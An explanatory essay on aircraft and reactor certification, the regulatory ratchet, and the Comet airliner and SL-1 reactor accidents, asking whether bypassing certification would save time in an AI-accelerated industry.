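# Accidents with rushed or novel hardware, the rules that followed, and what they suggest about skipping certification in an AI-driven industrial boom

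## Certification, regulatory ratchets and the question about AI

Certification is official approval, based on tests and analysis, that a design is safe enough for use. Airliners need it before they carry paying passengers, and nuclear reactors need a similar approval, called licensing, before anyone may build or run them. The process takes years in both industries, and many of its requirements were added after a particular accident. Accidents have also led governments to ground fleets, stop construction programs and, in a few cases, give up a technology for good. A country that rushes new machines into use may therefore save time, or it may lose more time after the first bad accident than approval would have taken.

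### Approving an aircraft

In the United States, the manufacturer applies for certification and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants it. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. The most important for novel hardware is an early phase in which the manufacturer and the FAA settle the "certification basis", the set of rules the design has to meet. If existing rules don't fit an unusual design, the FAA writes special conditions for it, grants an exemption, or accepts an "equivalent safety finding", which means the manufacturer reaches the same level of safety in another way.

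The maker then drafts a plan for each regulation, naming the test, analysis, inspection or simulation that will show compliance. Formal testing starts only after FAA staff have agreed on what will count as a pass. Inspectors check that the prototypes match the design on paper, and the agency authorizes and oversees flight tests while the maker corrects any faults. At the end the FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design. The factory and its quality control need a separate production certificate.

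The FAA delegates some of this work to qualified people and organizations, including units inside the manufacturers, as federal law allows. Its own certification service has a little over 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists to cover nearly every civil aircraft, engine and propeller in the country. The FAA maintains in *Airworthiness Certification* that companies have never certified themselves and that its own staff stay directly involved in anything new. Still, delegation can gradually become certification bypass, which means putting hardware into use without the usual approval, through an exemption, a different authority, delegation to the maker or a lighter test.

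The FAA's 2020 figures for certification time are five to nine years for a new aircraft type and three to five for an amended version of an existing one. The European regulator, EASA, sets five years for large aircraft and can extend that period, according to *Aircraft certification*. Recent Boeing projects have been delayed. The 737-10, the largest of the 737 MAX family, won approval in October 2026, nearly a decade after Boeing unveiled it, the Associated Press reported in *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Boeing (2026) counted nearly 1,000 test flights in the program. The 777-9 first flew in 2020 and still has no certificate. Dexter (2026), in *Boeing 777-9 впервые поднялся в воздух ещё в 2020 году* on the Russian technology site iXBT, blamed its General Electric engines for a delay into 2027. By November, Aviation Week expected another delay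 in *Where Is The Boeing 777X?*.

An engine that is not ready would delay an airliner whatever the certification rules. Some of the time people attribute to certification is engineering time, and skipping certification would save that time only if airlines flew with the engine's faults unfixed.

### Licensing a reactor

A type certificate covers every copy of a design, while a reactor license covers one plant on one site. A company that wants to build a plant submits a Safety Analysis Report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), containing the design, data on the site and an account of how the plant would behave in hypothetical accidents. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the staff review the site's geology and population, the design, the expected course of accidents, the applicant's competence and the emergency plans. The NRC must hold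 a public hearing before it issues a construction permit, and members of the public can petition to take part as full parties. Regulators can test an aircraft in flight before approving it, but they can't try out a power reactor first, so they rely mainly on documents that the applicant supplies.

An independent panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, has traditionally reviewed every application as well. A rule the NRC announced in November 2026 would limit the panel's reviews to novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The rule takes effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant objections.

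Under the older two-step process, a company gets a construction permit, builds the plant, and applies separately for an operating license. Since 1989 it has also been able to seek a combined license to build and operate, on condition that the finished plant passes a list of inspections and tests. A reactor vendor can have a standard design certified in advance, so that later applicants don't have to reargue the same points. According to the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*, a certification lasts 40 years, up from 15. In March 2026 the NRC added Part 53, an optional third licensing route for designs poorly suited to rules written for water-cooled reactors.

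The usual figures for how long reactor licensing takes are out of date. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), which wants faster reviews for advanced reactors, quoted NRC estimates of three to four years for a combined license and six to seven years for both steps of the two-step route. NRC staff used to have up to 42 months to complete a safety evaluation. Under milestones in force since May 2025, they have 18 months for a new reactor, and the NRC says its milestones are about 47 percent shorter on average across all types of request. Contested hearings often took years, but most should now finish in about a year under a rule described in *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (Newsroom America, 2026).

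The 18 months run from when the staff accept an application for review to when they complete the safety evaluation, which comes before the decision. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, calls for a binding 18-month limit on the decision itself, but the NRC has not yet written that rule.

TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, and the NRC authorized the construction permit in March 2026. NRC staff finished their review in 18 months instead of the planned 27, but much of the regulatory work came before the application. TerraPower's chief executive, Chris Levesque, counted more than four years of work with NRC staff, World Nuclear News reported in *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*. The plant also needs an operating license. If that takes another 18 months, the regulatory work will total at least five and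 a half years, though part of it can overlap with construction.

### The ratchet

The regulatory ratchet is the tendency of safety rules to tighten after accidents and not to loosen again. Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan used the metaphor in *Going by the Book* (1982), a study of how protective regulation becomes unreasonable in practice. They argued that scandals and disasters add rules, and little in the system removes them. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs made a related argument about government as a whole, that the state takes on new powers in a war or a depression and gives up only some of them afterwards. Bernard Cohen, a physicist who favored nuclear power, applied the idea to reactors in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) and blamed "regulatory ratcheting" for much of the rise in the cost of American plants. *The Regulatory Ratchet* (Lee, 2019)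 later applied it to American health care.

The economist Robin Hanson set out the logic of the ratchet argument on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Suppose people want stricter rules after a disaster but never want looser ones after a long period without one. Since disasters will happen now and then, the rules can only get stricter, and anyone who holds both attitudes might as well ask for the strictest rules today. The Incidental Economist's *Does Regulation Always Tighten?* accepts the logic but rejects the premise, because rules often weaken when special interests press for it. The NRC's shorter schedules also weigh against the premise, at least for procedure. The ratchet is better treated as a tendency that may not hold in a given case.

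Several mechanisms could drive a regulatory ratchet. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden, visible harms that put a problem on the political agenda. The public and officials learn of such an event at almost the same time, so officials have no time to decide quietly how to present it, and groups that already wanted stricter rules can cite it as an example.

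The size of the harm is a poor guide to the size of the reaction. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which did too little harm to measure, yet no new American nuclear plant began construction for decades afterwards. It also lists the suspicion that Covid-19, which killed millions, came from a laboratory. That suspicion has led to some efforts to ban risky virus research but no significant change in policy. Mad cow disease had little to do with genetically modified crops, yet opposition to those crops rose sharply in much of Europe in the years after it. By the list's own account, some cases were checked only lightly. It also consists mostly of events that activists managed to use, so it can't be used to estimate how often an accident passes without consequence.

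"Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation" (1999), by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, offers an explanation for reactions out of proportion to the harm. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. Each news story or worried conversation makes the example easier to recall, which leads to more stories and more worry. People who doubt the danger keep quiet because doubt looks callous, so agreement seems wider than it is. Stephen Breyer, who later joined the US Supreme Court, had reached a similar conclusion about rules against cancer risks in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). According to a summary by the lawyer Joshua Stein, Breyer found the rules often random and driven more by public relations than by sound policy.

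Regulators also have an incentive to delay, because an official who approves a design that later kills people may have to answer for it in public, while most of the people harmed by a three-year delay to a good design will never find out. In the R Street Institute's *A Nuclear Renaissance?*, the energy analyst Josiah Neeley complains that the NRC would not see it as a failure if no new plant ever came online, and that the surest way to avoid a meltdown is to have no new plants. His complaint is less true than it used to be, because the NRC now has to report when a safety evaluation runs past its milestone, which makes delay somewhat more visible.

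This explains why rules tighten, but it does less to explain why they stay tight after the fear fades. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Pitching Retrospective Review as a Cure for Regulatory Accumulation* gives a plausible explanation: agencies do not like to admit that an old rule failed, and companies that have already paid to comply do not want it reconsidered. A new firm with a new design might very much want the rule reconsidered, but it usually has less influence than established companies.

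### What an accident can cost

An accident can set an industry back by causing a stand-down, which is a temporary halt to all use of a type of hardware while investigators find the cause and engineers fix it. The time lost is fairly easy to count because a stand-down has start and end dates, although designers and factories may keep working during it.

A new rule can cost much less. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled some ten million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress phased in double hulls for tankers, according to AI Impacts, and oil continued to move by sea. But rules can also accumulate into a lasting rise in cost, which is the hardest loss to measure because it can't be traced to a single date or rule-maker. A large part of the worry is backfits, which are changes that a regulator requires in a plant already built or under construction. They can mean tearing out finished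 work.

A technology can also end altogether, either by law, as in Italy, where all nuclear plants closed after a referendum that followed Chernobyl, or because customers and investors abandon it. American utilities started no new reactors for decades, which can look like an end, but they kept running the old ones, and the NRC has renewed the operating licenses of 97 of them.

Four questions help to keep these losses apart when one looks at a particular accident.

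1. Did anyone rush the hardware past a known safeguard? If nobody at the time knew of the test that would have caught the fault, the accident says little about the cost of skipping tests.
2. What changed afterwards, in law, in engineering practice and in what customers would accept?
3. How much time did the field lose? One firm's lost years matter less if its rivals kept going. The share of an industry that slows down because of an accident at one firm or with one design is the spillover.
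4. What else could explain the loss?

People are quickest to skip the question about other causes, which is also the most contested one in nuclear power. The Regulatory Review's *Why U.S. Nuclear Licensing Moves So Slowly* (2026) lists licensing rules alongside cheap natural gas, changing electricity markets, expensive financing, the risk of botched construction and the unresolved politics of waste. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of licensing delays in the 1970s, cites forty years of scholarship that has not settled how much of the growth in costs came from changes in licensing. Safety rules were already tightening before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and utilities had already canceled many planned plants, so dating the industry's whole decline from the accident overstates its effect.

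### The question about AI

Suppose AI takes over much of the design, research and factory work behind physical goods, so that firms develop and build new aircraft, reactors and rockets far faster. In such an AI-driven industrial acceleration, an approval that takes five years or more would make up much more of the wait for each machine, and many more firms would be waiting. Reviews might speed up too, since NRC staff are already trying generative AI on applications, but probably not as much as the supply of designs. Firms would push harder for exemptions, lighter tests and friendlier authorities, and some of their requests would be reasonable. But putting more new designs into service with less testing would also make a public failure more likely, and the stand-down or new rules that followed could delay machines that had nothing wrong with them. Whether skipping certification would still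 save time overall depends a good deal on how long such delays have been in the past and how much of them the accidents really caused.

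## The de Havilland Comet, 1952 to 1958

The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers, and three broke up in flight within two years of its first service. Its British maker began the design in September 1946, aiming for an aircraft more advanced than the propeller airliners of the day. The state airline, BOAC, and the Ministry of Supply ordered it in January 1947, two and a half years before a prototype flew, but it was not fully certified until early 1952, after months of proving flights. Regular service began on 2 May. Most of the evidence on what went wrong comes from the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), produced by a public inquiry under the judge Lord Cohen.

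For its jet engines to be economical, the Comet had to be light and cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. At that height, the pressure in the cabin was about 8.25 pounds per square inch higher than outside, a difference some 50 percent greater than usual. The skin, less than a millimeter thick, stretched on every climb and relaxed on every descent. Repeated loading and unloading can break metal that would easily bear the same load once. Engineers call this fatigue, and the first article on it appeared in 1837, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*. But engineers worried about it mainly in parts that go through many thousands or millions of load cycles, and a cabin goes through only one per flight.

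### Three break-ups

On 2 May 1953, exactly a year after the first service, a Comet broke up in a severe thunderstorm six minutes after leaving Calcutta, killing all 43 people aboard. An Indian court reported within the month that violent gusts, or the pilot's handling of the aircraft, had overstressed the airframe. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the court also recommended a closer study of the wreckage to find which part failed first. The official cause has never changed, and Cohen saw no good reason to doubt it, so the accident shouldn't be counted as a proven fatigue failure.

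On 10 January 1954, G-ALYP, the Comet that had flown the first passenger service, left Rome for London. It was near 27,000 feet when a radio message from the crew stopped mid-sentence, and burning wreckage fell into the sea off Elba. All 35 people aboard died. BOAC stopped its Comet passenger flights at once, but the minister left the certificate in force.

Engineers from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which ran most of British certification, then listed everything that might have brought the aircraft down. They considered vibrating control surfaces, gusts, faulty controls, fatigue in the wing, a burst window and fire, which they thought most likely. They modified the fleet to guard against each possibility, even putting steel plate around the turbines although no blade of that engine had ever failed. They did not suspect fatigue in the cabin itself, because de Havilland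 had put a test cabin through 18,000 pressure cycles.

The Air Safety Board, which advised the minister, admitted in early March that it couldn't rule out a common cause for the Calcutta and Elba crashes. It recommended a return to service anyway, on the ground that the engineers had done everything humanly possible. When flights resumed on 23 March, the navy had recovered the engines, the middle of the wing and parts of the rear fuselage, but not the piece of cabin roof where the break had begun. On 8 April another Comet, G-ALYY, broke up near 35,000 feet on its way from Rome to Cairo and fell into deep water off Naples, killing all 21 people aboard. BOAC stopped flying Comets the day it heard, and within days the government withdrew the aircraft's certificate.

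Cohen blamed nobody for the decision to resume flights. He found that authorities in Britain and elsewhere did not normally ground a whole type after one unexplained accident. More recently, the Boeing 737 MAX kept flying after its first crash, in 2018. The forensic engineer Sean Brady calls the decision on the Comet a horrible mistake and describes mounting commercial and political pressure to make it. The decision was defensible by the standards of 1954, but the reasoning was weak. The engineers had dealt with every cause they could think of, and the authorities treated that as nearly as good as finding the actual cause.

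After the Naples crash, Sir Arnold Hall, who directed the government's Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE) at Farnborough, decided on 18 April to test a complete cabin for fatigue. The cabin had failed by 24 June, 67 days later. The first suspension of flights had lasted 71 days, so an equally determined effort in January could have revealed the fatigue problem at about the time the Comet went back into service, though nobody then saw a reason to give the cabin priority.

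### The tank at Farnborough

Hall's team took G-ALYU, a Comet with 1,230 pressurized flights behind it, and submerged its cabin in a tank of water. They repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure and then released it, while bending the wings to imitate gusts. Water hardly compresses, so a water-filled cabin does little damage when it splits. Air at the same pressure would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence.

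De Havilland expected a cabin to last about 10,000 flights. The test cabin tore open from the corner of an escape hatch after 1,830 cycles in the tank, bringing its total to 3,060. The aircraft that broke up off Elba had made 1,290 pressurized flights, and the one that broke up off Naples had made 900.

Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, thought it improbable that two aircraft would both fail at around a third of the life of the one tested in the tank, though he could suggest no other cause for the accidents. Percy Walker, who ran the structures department at the RAE, replied that when stress is high, nominally identical structures can differ in life by at least nine to one, and these three differed by little more than three to one. The tank test was also gentler than real flying because it left out vibration and the loads of takeoff and landing.

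In August a fishing boat trawled up the missing piece of the Elba aircraft's roof. It showed fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole, near the corner of an opening for a radio aerial. This established fatigue as the cause of the Elba crash about as firmly as an investigation can. The Naples wreckage stayed on the seabed, and Cohen said only that the same cause was "at least possible" there.

### Why de Havilland's own tests misled it

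The rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓ times its working pressure without permanent deformation and to have a design strength of twice the working pressure. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for 2½ times working pressure and tested to twice. Its engineers believed, and the Air Registration Board agreed, that a cabin undamaged at twice working pressure would never fail from fatigue at working pressure. For the tests, they built a 26-foot front section and a 24-foot center section. They pressurized the front section above working pressure about 30 times, up to twice that pressure, then cycled it another 2,000 times at slightly above working pressure. The Comet entered service on the basis of these tests.

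British specialists did not begin to think that cabins needed their own fatigue test until mid-1952, when the Comet was already carrying passengers. In June 1953 the Air Registration Board proposed a test of 15,000 cycles at somewhat more than working pressure. That summer de Havilland pressurized the same front section another 16,000 times, but only to about working pressure, before the skin cracked at a window corner. No Comet in service had then made more than about 800 pressurized flights, so the safety margin appeared to be more than twentyfold.

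The earlier overload had spoiled the test. At double pressure, the stress in small areas around the window corners was high enough to stretch the aluminum alloy permanently. When the pressure came off, the surrounding, still-elastic skin returned to its old size and squeezed the stretched spots. Working pressure then had to overcome that squeeze before it could pull on the corners, so each cycle did them much less harm. The Comets that carried passengers never had this accidental protection. Brady writes that de Havilland tested every Comet to twice its working pressure, which would have strengthened the whole fleet, but the inquiry's figures contradict him.

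| Cabin | Highest test pressure, as a multiple of working pressure | Pressure cycles | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's front test section | 2 | about 18,000 | window corner |
| G-ALYU, in the tank | 1⅓ | 3,060 | escape hatch |
| G-ALYP, off Elba | 1⅓ | 1,290 | aerial opening in the roof |
| G-ALYY, off Naples | 1⅓ | 900 | unknown |

The FAA attributes the test section's long life largely to the overload. Cohen's technical assessors more cautiously called it at least a partial explanation. They pointed out that de Havilland had closed off the section with a stiff bulkhead close to the windows, which could have raised or lowered the stresses there.

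De Havilland's calculations didn't reveal the problem either. The company calculated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the corners, less than half the 65,000 or so at which the alloy breaks, but this was an average over two or three inches of skin. The RAE later used strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, to estimate the stress at the very edge at 43,000. De Havilland objected that the test at double pressure would then have produced 86,000 and broken the cabin. But the metal at the corner had stretched instead of breaking, so the stress there never rose that high.

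Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, told the inquiry he knew that an overload might lengthen a specimen's life. He thought the 1953 result was good enough to leave ample room for this, and Cohen found that reasonable given what engineers then knew. Harper's testimony makes the gap in knowledge narrower than it first appears, because he knew of the effect but misjudged its size.

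### Whether anyone skipped a safeguard

De Havilland did more than the certification rules required, so the Comet is not a case of skipped certification. The FAA points out that the aircraft still broke a general British rule that the chance of a disastrous fatigue failure must be extremely remote, but the tests then in use could not reveal this. The same gap existed in the United States. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) recounts that the US Air Force accepted Boeing's B-47 bomber after testing only its static strength, then lost four of them to fatigue within a month in 1958.

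Some people at the inquiry criticized the Air Registration Board for leaving detailed inspection to the manufacturers' own inspectors, whom it supervised with a small staff. Cohen rejected a proposal to put all inspectors directly under the Board, because he thought the producer had to remain responsible for its product. De Havilland's staff had drilled holes at the ends of small manufacturing cracks near the aerial openings of G-ALYP, a normal way to stop cracks from spreading, but in one case they left no record of approval. That crack played no part in the break-up. More independent inspectors might have caught the missing paperwork, but the real fault was in the drawings they would have used to check the aircraft.

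### The story of the square windows

The Comet's known failures began at the aerial opening and the escape hatch. Popular accounts blame square passenger windows, but the windows had rounded corners. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) records windows 16.6 inches wide and 14 inches high, with a corner radius of 3 inches.

The passenger windows were also weak. In 1960 Atkinson and colleagues reported on another Comet cabin that they had put through 11,319 pressure cycles. Cracks appeared at nine windows and two escape hatches, but not at the aerial openings. The first appeared at a window after 5,248 cycles. Every crack began at a rivet hole near a corner, not at the edge of the opening. The corners raised the stress over an area of skin, and a sharp-edged hole in that area could perhaps triple that raised stress. Rounder windows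 or thicker skin would have helped. De Havilland proposed to redesign the openings and thicken the skin.

Inspection could hardly have made up for the design. By the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long, that part of the skin had used up about 90 percent of its life. The researchers found cracks that short only because they knew where to look and had stripped off the paint.

### New rules and new ways to design

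In November 1954, before the Cohen inquiry had reported, the Air Registration Board announced that makers of some new aircraft types would have to provide at least two airframes, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. The formal British rule took effect on 1 July 1956 and required a fatigue test on a complete pressure cabin that "has not been used previously for strength test work". De Havilland's 1953 fatigue test had used only part of a cabin, and that part had already been through strength tests.

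The accidents also changed how engineers thought about cracks. The Comet was a "safe-life" design, meaning its makers estimated how long the structure would last without significant cracking and planned to repair or replace parts after that. If the estimate was wrong, little would stop a crack from spreading. In the late 1950s airliner makers turned to "fail-safe" design, in which other parts can carry the load when one breaks, and a cracked structure stays strong long enough for inspectors to find the crack. Boeing designed the 707 this way. A later analysis that Wanhill and colleagues cite found that the Comet's shell could have survived large cracks along some lines but not along others, where it would have needed extra straps to stop them.

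Later accidents exposed faults in fail-safe design too. In 1969 an American F-111 fighter-bomber lost a wing after only 107 flight hours, because its makers had missed a flaw nearly an inch long in a new steel part. The US Air Force then adopted "damage tolerance", under which designers assume that a new aircraft already contains cracks and must show that these will grow too slowly to cause a failure before an inspection finds them. Where inspection is impossible, they must show that the cracks will not cause a failure within twice the planned service life. In 1977 a Boeing 707 freighter lost half its tailplane. The spar that failed had a backup load path, but the specified inspections would not have found the crack in time. Boeing had stiffened the tailplane for a heavier version of the aircraft without a new full-scale fatigue test, which the rules of the time did not require.

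This history only partly fits the regulatory ratchet. The Air Registration Board said its tank tests should stay until engineers understood fatigue much better, which suggests that it might have relaxed them one day. The first fail-safe rules did not require a full-scale fatigue test, and regulators later exempted some new versions of approved aircraft from such tests. They have since ended that exemption, so a modified design now needs its own test too. The requirements grew because particular designs had failed in ways that earlier tests missed.

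### How much time the accidents cost

Airline passengers did not fly in a Comet again until four and a half years after Naples, when the larger Comet 4 opened the first transatlantic jet service on 4 October 1958. The accidents caused only part of that gap, because de Havilland would have needed some of those years to develop a transatlantic version anyway. But the Comet 2 went only to military users, and de Havilland built just one Comet 3. The Boeing 707 began Atlantic service on 26 October, according to Aerossurance, so de Havilland's lead, originally more than six years, was down to 22 days.

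Rival programs barely slowed down. Boeing's prototype for the 707 first flew in July 1954, three months after the Comet lost its certificate, and the Soviet airline Aeroflot put the Tupolev Tu-104 into passenger service in September 1956. Passengers in the West went without jets for more than four years, and a sound Comet 2 or 3 might have carried some of them sooner. But large-scale jet travel depended more on the 707, and there is little sign that the Comet accidents delayed it. De Havilland may even have helped its competitors by publishing what it had learned and discussing it with foreign organizations. The 707 was also bigger than the Comet 4, so Boeing might have taken the lead even without the accidents.

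A fleet with a fatigue problem can sometimes keep flying. After the B-47 losses in 1958, the US Air Force kept flying the bombers under limits on weight, speed and maneuvers while mechanics inspected and reworked more than 1,600 of them in a little over a year. By then, investigators knew which parts were cracking. Nobody knew which parts of the Comet were cracking when it returned to service in March 1954, and its passengers had not agreed to a military level of risk.

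## The SL-1 reactor explosion and the US Army's small reactors

On the night of 3 January 1961, a small Army reactor called SL-1 exploded at the National Reactor Testing Station in Idaho and killed the three men working on it. It was the first fatal accident at an American power reactor. The company operating the reactor and the officials overseeing it knew of several faults but kept it running, whereas De Havilland had tested the Comet beyond what the rules required and missed a danger that few engineers understood.

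### A power plant for the Arctic

Starting in 1953, the United States built dozens of manned radar stations across the Arctic, called the Distant Early Warning Line, to watch for Soviet bombers. The stations ran on diesel fuel, which was expensive and sometimes dangerous to deliver. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor*, the Army wanted a nuclear plant that would fit into cargo planes in three or four pieces and that soldiers could assemble in a few hours. It was to supply about 1,000 kilowatts for at least three years on one load of fuel.

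The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2024) dates the Army Nuclear Power Program to 1954, when the Secretary of Defense authorized small plants for remote bases. The Army worked with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which at the time both developed and regulated nuclear power. Argonne National Laboratory designed the Arctic prototype for the AEC. In this design, water boiled inside the reactor vessel and the steam went straight to a turbine, which saved the weight of a second set of pipes and heat exchangers.

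The AEC thought such a remote, low-powered reactor did not need a containment building, a sealed structure strong enough to hold in radioactive material after an accident. The vessel stood in a steel silo instead.

The core had a more serious weakness in its control rods, which absorb neutrons to keep the chain reaction from sustaining itself, a state called criticality. SL-1 relied on five cross-shaped rods, and the central one absorbed so many neutrons that raising it alone could make the reactor critical, even with the other four fully inserted.

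SL-1 belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and did not go through ordinary licensing. Two groups of AEC reviewers approved the design in February 1958 for up to 3 megawatts of heat and asked for a new hazards report before anyone ran it at higher power. *SL-1 Accident* (1961), the AEC's own investigation report, explains that the reviewers had no assigned role after that. In late 1960 the AEC's Idaho office rejected a proposal to run the reactor at 8.5 megawatts but allowed 4.7. The office did not consider this a significant change, although it was more than 50% above the power the reviewers had approved.

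### Faults that people knew about

The designers had meant to mix boron, which absorbs neutrons, into the fuel. The boron would gradually burn away, compensating for the fuel being used, so the reactor could run for years without refueling. When the mixture proved difficult to develop, they sped up the fuel order by leaving the boron out and welding thin strips of aluminum and boron to the sides of the fuel assemblies. This is the clearest case of haste in the project. The strips bowed and deteriorated, and some of the boron was lost. This made the core more reactive, so the control rods had more reactivity to hold back, and a shorter lift of the central rod was enough to start the reactor.

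The strips may also have squeezed the narrow sheaths in which the rods moved. Rods had stuck many times, and most witnesses blamed seals in the drive machinery. One chief operator thought the sheaths were closing up, because a dummy rod had gone into one of them only after several inches were cut off its end. The investigators suspected that the old trouble with the seals had kept people from recognizing a new problem. After a study of the boron loss, the formal recommendation was to stop the routine fuel inspections and keep operating.

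The contractor Combustion Engineering took over the reactor in February 1959 and began drafting operating procedures that summer, but never finished a set that satisfied the AEC. The training instructions for reassembling the rod drives gave the mechanical steps without a clear warning of what could happen if someone lifted a rod too far.

The contractor also suggested having its own staff supervise the night shifts. The AEC rejected this for routine work because it wanted to learn how the plant would run with only a military crew. The AEC's Idaho staff made periodic safety visits, but these did not cover the nuclear safety of reactor operations.

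Curtis Nelson, who chaired the AEC's investigation, wrote that a prudent operator would not have kept the reactor running in that condition without a thorough review. So people passed over known safeguards, partly out of haste, but neglect seems to have done at least as much harm. Atomic Insights' *Accident Consequences* suggests that managers did not want to delay the project, but it also describes tight budgets and too few staff. The AEC had decided not to give further development of SL-1 a high priority.

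### 3 January 1961

The contractor had shut the reactor down on 23 December for the holidays and annual maintenance, and planned to restart it on 4 January. Crews lowered the water in the vessel by about two feet. On 3 January the day shift disconnected the control rods from their drives to reach the core, then inserted 44 wires to measure the flow of neutrons. The evening crew of three, alone at the site, had to reconnect the rods, which involved lifting each one about three inches by hand.

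At 9:01 p.m. somebody raised the central rod much farther. General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation* (1962) estimates that the core would have gone critical with the rod at about 16.7 inches. A reactor just past criticality gains power slowly enough to control, because some of its neutrons emerge seconds after the atoms split. By 20 inches SL-1 was far past criticality, and the neutrons released at the instant of fission were enough on their own to make the reaction grow. Power rose by a factor of about 2.7 every four thousandths of a second.

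The power surge peaked at around 19 billion watts, more than 6,000 times the reactor's rated power, and vaporized parts of the fuel. SL-1's chain reaction depended on water to slow neutrons down, so the surge ended as steam replaced water in the core. It released 130 megawatt-seconds of nuclear energy, roughly what a gallon of gasoline contains.

Most of the destruction came from the water. Steam in the core threw a seven-foot column of water up through the empty space below the lid at 160 feet per second. When the water hit the lid, an effect engineers call water hammer raised the pressure to about 10,000 pounds per square inch, although the steam behind it had been at only 500. The impact shot heavy shield plugs out of the lid, tore the vessel from its pipes and lifted it about nine feet before it fell back into place. The sequence took two to four seconds. General Electric's team had not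 expected so much damage from such a small surge, and concluded that the worst effects would not have occurred in an open-topped vessel.

Two of the men died immediately and the third about two hours later. Because of the radiation, rescuers could stay inside for only a minute at a time. But more than 99.99 percent of the fission products stayed in the building, according to Atomic Insights, and surveyors found that only the yard around the reactor needed quarantine. The central rod turned out to matter much more than the lack of containment, even though the missing containment looks like the worst omission in the design.

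Nobody knows why the rod went up so far. The AEC's investigators thought it might have stuck and then come free while someone was pulling hard. General Electric's team later had men lift a weighted copy of the rod, and most managed it with little difficulty. The team concluded that someone had raised the rod by hand with less than maximum effort, but admitted it had no positive proof.

Ignorance of the danger is not a convincing explanation either. Other soldiers trained on SL-1 told investigators that they knew the central rod could start the reactor, and that they had often talked about yanking it out if the Russians came to their radar station. The AEC's investigators absolved the military crew as a group. They assigned immediate responsibility to the contractor and some responsibility to several levels of the AEC.

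### Twenty inches or twenty-six

Accounts differ on how far the rod had risen. The Atomic Energy Commission's investigators, writing before anyone had taken the vessel apart, calculated that the rod must have moved more than about 20 inches. General Electric later found the rod's blade, the part that absorbs neutrons, jammed in its sheath at the 20-inch position, with no sign that it had moved after jamming.

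The larger figure, 26¼ inches, comes from Jay Kunze, a General Electric physicist quoted by Idaho National Laboratory, and refers to the extension rod above the blade. The water hammer had crushed the tube around the rod, trapping the rod at 26¼ inches, and scratches showed that the impact with the ceiling had then driven it back down. The two measurements probably also reflect slightly different moments. The blade is the better guide to what set off the surge, because its position determined how many neutrons the core lost, and the team's calculations from 20 inches fit the rest of the evidence. Either distance is many times what the job required.

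### New rules and a long stand-down

At a congressional hearing in June 1961, AEC commissioner Robert Wilson said that new designs would not allow a reactor to go critical when a single control rod moved, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath*. This became known as the stuck-rod rule, which requires a reactor to stay shut down even with its most effective rod stuck all the way out. The rule protects against both a rod that fails to drop in an emergency and one that somebody pulls out by mistake.

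Atomic Insights notes that several other reactor programs already followed the rule before the accident, so SL-1 mainly turned good practice into a general requirement. Designers also added drives that limit how fast a rod can come out, which Touran (2022) lists among the lessons of SL-1.

The AEC surveyed the shutdown procedures and control equipment at all 47 licensed reactors in the country and tightened the operating limits in some licenses. It ordered the managers of its own reactors to check their shutdown margins and to allow operation and maintenance only under fully qualified supervisors. Wilson wanted every AEC or licensed reactor to have periodic inspections by independent groups, which SL-1 had lacked.

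The stricter procedures that followed caused long delays for other reactors at the Idaho site. In Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, Joe Hensheid, who supervised a low-power test facility there, recalls that two-page instructions grew into thick books, with formal sign-offs at each stage. Some reactors took two years to restart, while committees met and nobody ran experiments. Hensheid admits that the old procedures "weren't much" but remembers getting a lot done with them.

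The accident plainly caused this stand-down, which also affected reactors that did not share SL-1's faults. Some review was overdue at a laboratory that ran reactors from two-page notes, but it is hard to believe that every reactor needed two years of it. The stuck-rod rule dealt directly with the fault that killed the crew, while much of the delay came from rewriting other procedures.

### Whether SL-1 ended the Army program

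The explosion had no apparent effect on the Army's plans for small reactors, according to Idaho National Laboratory, though the Army eventually gave them up. The Army shut down its reactor on the Greenland ice cap to review the control rods and procedures, but about a month after the accident, the contractor Aerojet-General sent a new prototype, ML-1, to Idaho on an Army trailer.

ML-1 was supposed to fit on a truck and move with the troops. It used nitrogen gas as a coolant instead of water, and in September 1962 it became the smallest nuclear plant on record to produce electricity. It rarely ran for more than a few days before a leak or a failed weld stopped it. By its final shutdown in May 1964, it had run for only 664 hours, less than a month. The design needed better materials than anyone had. When Aerojet took the reactor apart, it found that temperatures above 1,200 degrees Fahrenheit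 had corroded the steel pipes carrying the gas.

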